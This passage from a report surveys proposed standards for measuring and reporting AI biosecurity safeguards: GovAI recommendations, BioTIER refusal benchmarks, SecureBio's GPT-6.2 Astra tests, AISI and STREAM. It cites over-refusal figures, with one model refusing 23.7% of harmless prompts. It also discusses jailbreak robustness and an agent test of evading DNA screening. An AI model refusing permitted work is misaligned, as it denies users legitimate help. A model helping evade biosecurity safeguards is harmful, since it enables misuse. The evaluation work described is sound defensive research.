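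These laws only partly address coverage. The EU code requires developers to assess four kinds of risk, but doesn't require an error rate for each. Under the DSA template, platforms count removals using a detailed list of harms, from animal cruelty to self-harm, but report accuracy by classifier. A reader can therefore learn how many self-harm posts a platform removed, but not what share of such posts it missed, unless the platform uses a separate classifier for self-harm and gives it its own row.

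## Proposed standards for reporting how well safeguards work

Several research groups and public bodies have proposed that developers report more about their safeguards than the law requires. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) addresses many of the gaps in the system cards. Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They argue that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

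### GovAI's seven recommendations

Sudarshan and Righetti make seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and a false positive rate on harmless prompts.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment, not once per model.
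4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as models give more help with biology within the same capability tier.
5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other kinds of oversight if such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

### A shared benchmark for biology

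Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe a benchmark that fits the first recommendation closely. They work at SecureBio, the organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three groups:

| Group | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
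| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. They counted a response as a refusal if a filter blocked the request or the model declined to give the information. Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the 398 risky prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. It would therefore rank first by risky prompts refused but last by harmless prompts answered. It probably refuses less than 23.7% of everyday biology prompts, because most of the harmless prompts it refused, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, were close to dangerous subjects.

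The averages hid a weakness that showed up in the results by category. The four models with the best scores on risky prompts, all from Anthropic, refused between 94% and 96% of them. A single subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts they wrongly answered. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that is about six of roughly 14 failures. These four models answered up to 83% of the prompts on that subject, and most of the 52 models answered all of them. A buyer who saw only the 96% refusal rate would expect a few scattered failures and would not know that an attacker could usually get an answer on that subject.

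BioTIER doesn't measure an attack success rate, since it includes no jailbreaks, long conversations or prompts in other languages. It also doesn't check whether an answer is accurate enough to help an attacker. A developer would need a separate robustness test, as GovAI recommends.

### Reporting robustness

GovAI's second recommendation has two parts. The first covers how easily people can bypass a safeguard. Measuring this requires an agreed unit, which Anthropic's synthetic and human tests lacked. A standard would have to define what counts as an attempt and as a success, and specify the testers' skill and how much time they had.

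The second part is how well the model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards, which was the main question in the dispute over Fable 5. A bypass matters less if the model then gives poor answers.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives evidence on this second part for one model. Companies that make DNA to order check their orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio has a test of whether an AI agent can evade these checks. An unreleased version of the model, which OpenAI supplied without biological safeguards, scored 69.8%. All the versions with the safeguards planned for release refused every request. These results show how much dangerous ability the safeguards blocked, but not how hard it would be to bypass them.

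*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, takes a simpler approach. It sets a minimal standard of reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a fixed set of widely available jailbreaks. Several leading models don't yet meet this standard.

### Results for each deployment

A company may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers. SecureBio's results on the DNA test show why GovAI wants separate reporting for each of these deployments:

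| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Safeguards planned for release (three versions) | 100% |

The classifiers blocked every request, so a single result for the product would have been 100% throughout. With the classifiers off, the first version almost never refused, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request under the same conditions. SecureBio points out that a company might switch classifiers off for trusted customers, who would then depend on the model's own refusals. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem, and released the model on 17 November.

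The 2.1% figure may somewhat overstate the danger, because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. However, SecureBio warns that the same help could work for a harmful sequence.

Non-public deployments can also differ from the documented product. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap, disclosed in Anthropic's own risk report, during which contractors exchanged 133 million messages with models that had no biology classifiers running. Recall measured on the public version of Claude would not indicate how well those exchanges were protected.

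The word "evaluation" can also refer to different kinds of tests. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) separates tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and the effect of AI access on what people can do. If evaluators labeled each published result as one of these four, readers would be less likely to credit a classifier for refusals that came from the chatbot itself.

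### Changes after release

Marshall and colleagues tested four models again on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, with the same prompts and grading. Three of the four results changed substantially:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | Risky prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

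Between the first run and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from last to second among the four models. In the first run, none of its refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July almost all of them did. Google had evidently changed the safeguards without renaming the model. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered hardly changed, so the extra protection didn't cause many more false alarms on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 answered about 59 more of the 398 risky prompts in July than in the first run, and a customer relying on its launch documentation would not have known.

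Such changes may come in occasional jumps. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests of models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. If every result carried a date, readers would know that it might no longer apply. GovAI's fifth recommendation would also require developers to explain how they reassess their safeguards.

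GovAI's fourth recommendation is that developers specify in advance how safeguard requirements rise as models become more capable within a tier. Developers assign models to capability tiers, and each tier requires certain safeguards. OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent in its "High" tier for biology in July 2025 and still had GPT-5.5 there in April 2026. If a tier has only one set of requirements, a model that barely enters it must meet the same requirements as one that almost qualifies for the next.

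### False alarms under trusted access

The last two recommendations are about who gets access, but they also affect how to calculate a false positive rate. BioTIER's middle group contains questions that a verified researcher should be able to ask and a member of the public should not. Suppose a classifier blocks 240 of the 249 prompts in the most dangerous group, 120 of the 149 in the middle group and 10 of the 144 harmless ones:

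| User | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 360 of 398 (90%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Verified researcher | 240 of 249 (96%) | 130 of 293 (44%) |

The classifier makes the same decisions in both rows. A virology laboratory that saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how often the classifier would interrupt its work.

Relaxing the restrictions for researchers solves that problem but creates others. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may share login details, and that checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intentions. GovAI therefore pairs weaker restrictions with additional oversight. For example, a developer could log the researchers' requests and have staff review a sample.

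GovAI returned to trusted access in October 2026 with *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, in which Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues list it first among five priorities. They found that evaluations had concentrated on the standard public product and covered trusted access programmes less consistently.

### Safeguard levels

GovAI also sketches a way to combine results into "safeguard levels". An evaluator would assess all the safeguards together, including the model's own protections, access controls and monitoring after release. The combined level would help the evaluator judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against particular kinds of attacker. For example, a service might be safe enough against a curious amateur but not against a well-funded group of experts.

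The overall score would depend heavily on how the individual scores are combined. Suppose a service scores 5 out of 5 for its classifiers, 5 for monitoring and 1 for access controls. Averaging these scores gives 3.7, while taking the lowest gives 1. The average might be fairer if good monitoring compensates for weak identity checks, but the lowest score is safer if an attacker can do all the damage before anyone reviews the records.

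Sudarshan and Righetti call the framework preliminary. A regulator could use a single level to set a minimum, but a company adding its own safeguards would still need the separate results, just as it needs recall and the false positive rate as well as an F1 score.

### The UK AI Security Institute's principles

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, takes a more flexible approach and sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan justify its conclusion. AISI supplies a short template for documenting these steps.

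The first step, stating a requirement, makes it possible to interpret the later figures. Suppose a developer decides that a biology student with no hacking experience must not be able to get a complete weapons protocol within 100 hours. A test in which such students fail for 100 hours is then direct evidence that the safeguard meets the requirement, whereas 95% recall on typed questions is not. Anthropic came close to stating such a requirement when it wrote that Fable 5's classifiers should withstand several days of attack by top experts.

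AISI's approach makes it harder to compare developers because each sets its own requirement. One could require its safeguards to resist amateurs for 10 hours and another could require them to resist experts for 1,000 hours, and both could truthfully report success. GovAI's shared benchmarks would make results comparable, but a developer could score well on them without showing that its safeguards are strong enough for a particular threat. The two approaches therefore work better together. A developer could state its own requirement and also publish its results on the shared benchmarks.

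AISI's later paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the example, a hypothetical developer estimates how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards, then uses a mathematical model to estimate how many attackers that effort would deter and therefore how much risk remains. The result can be no better than the assumptions about how many people would try and how soon they would give up, but readers can see and dispute those assumptions.

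### STREAM, a checklist for capability tests

*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, with a detailed checklist, for how developers report benchmarks of what AI models know and can do in chemistry and biology. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM doesn't cover classifiers, but many of its questions would also apply to them.

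*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) applied the checklist to three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three were weak on example test questions and on the exact conditions under which the developers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the results show the gaps it was meant to fill, not whether it has changed how anyone reports evaluations.

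Several of STREAM's criteria would carry over to a classifier's model card almost unchanged:

| STREAM asks for | Equivalent for a safety classifier |
|---|---|
| Number of test items and an example | Number of harmful and harmless items, with an example of each |
| How the testers scored answers | Who labelled the items, and under what policy |
| Model version tested | Versions of the classifier and of any chatbot it protects |
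| Safeguards active during the test | Whether the test covered the classifier alone or the whole system |
| Measures of uncertainty | Confidence intervals for recall and the false positive rate |

Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 would fail the criteria in the first two rows. STREAM also recommends reporting how human experts performed on the same questions. For a classifier, a comparison with the previous version on the same items would be more useful, and Meta did provide one.

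STREAM would also need additions, because it covers capability tests, which have no false positives in the sense used for classifiers and no threshold for blocking content. A developer could complete every item on the present checklist without disclosing a classifier's false positive rate or blocking threshold.

### General standards from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting templates for all kinds of AI documentation. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first public draft, was published in July and covers datasets and models. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST accepted comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final version to a standards organisation, which could develop it into a voluntary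 standard. NIST says the next revision may be the final one.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, criticized an earlier outline. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the group wanted more attention to whole systems and a statement of whether training and test data overlap. A guard model tested on items from its own training data can appear more accurate than it will be on new content.

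ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification from two international standards bodies, is narrower and sets out methods for measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform. An agreed method of calculation could supply the formulas missing from the EU's reporting template, but platforms could still apply them to very different samples.

### Objections to common reporting

If every developer reports the same benchmark, some will train their models to pass it. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this risk for BioTIER, whose prompts developers can request. To detect such training, they keep back a hold-out set of similar prompts. If a model refused 95% of the shared risky prompts but only 75% of the held-out ones, its developer probably trained it on the benchmark or on very similar prompts.

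A hold-out set can't reveal a weakness that both sets share. A developer could strengthen its classifier against every threat on the list and still leave it open to a kind the experts overlooked. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues recommend varied attack tests and regular revision of the categories. But a benchmark that changes needs its own version numbers, or readers may think a safeguard has improved when the test has only become easier.

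Cost is a more serious objection to some measures than to others. Running BioTIER ten times takes 5,420 responses per deployment, and software can collect and grade them. Expert attacks are far more expensive. Anthropic's testing of one classifier system took 1,736 hours. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed the model in the meantime. Requiring repeat expert testing for every small update could delay useful fixes.

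Business groups have raised a broader form of this concern. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about NIST's outline, asked for standards "grounded in operational realities" that also support innovation and competitiveness. The proposals partly meet this request with short templates, and Sudarshan and Righetti say developers can act on their recommendations now. The measures that take little work seem easy to justify. For example, a developer that has already run a benchmark can publish the false positive rate and the results by category with almost no extra work.

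The remaining objection is that detailed results could help attackers. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, suggests publishing a general description of the method and one example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of a virus. Marshall and colleagues similarly published their most worrying result, how often models failed on the weakest subject, but identified the subject only by a code.

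That choice can keep a company that uses one of these models from learning what the weak subject is and adding a filter for it. SecureBio can share the prompts with developers who request them for legitimate testing, so the people best placed to fix the weakness can learn what it is.

### Adoption and remaining gaps

The evaluator SecureBio has made the clearest commitment so far. It helped write AEF-1, a standard for independent AI assessments, and has adopted it. SecureBio has committed to testing models as close as possible to the form users will receive, and to also requesting versions without safeguards. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of its own work against AEF-1.

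OpenAI's cooperation with that test is partial evidence that GovAI's approach is practical. The company provided several versions of one model, and SecureBio tested them on a benchmark with both risky and harmless prompts. This doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing such results for every deployment. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun exploring structured documentation of their safeguards, inspired by safety cases. This documentation is closer to AISI's approach.

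The proposals have much in common, but they are not fully independent. Righetti helped write both STREAM and the GovAI report, and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote both STREAM and BioTIER. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in its content.

GovAI's October report could lead to firmer requirements, because it explains how developers can meet the EU's Code of Practice. Some of its nine recommendations depend on a revised code or new guidance from the AI Office.

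The table compares the three proposals that deal most directly with reporting tests of advanced AI models. "Open" means the developer chooses the evidence.

| Information | GovAI | AISI | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Yes, on harmless prompts | Open | Not applicable |
| Attack success | Yes, as ease of bypass | Evidence required, measure open | Not applicable |
| Calibration | No | Open | No |
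| Subgroup error | No | Open | No |
| Coverage | By category of biological risk | Depends on the stated requirement | Describes what the capability test covers |
| Classifier threshold | No | Open | No |
| Versions and updates | By deployment, with reassessment | Reassessment after release | Model version tested |
| Full adoption by a developer | None known | None known | None known |
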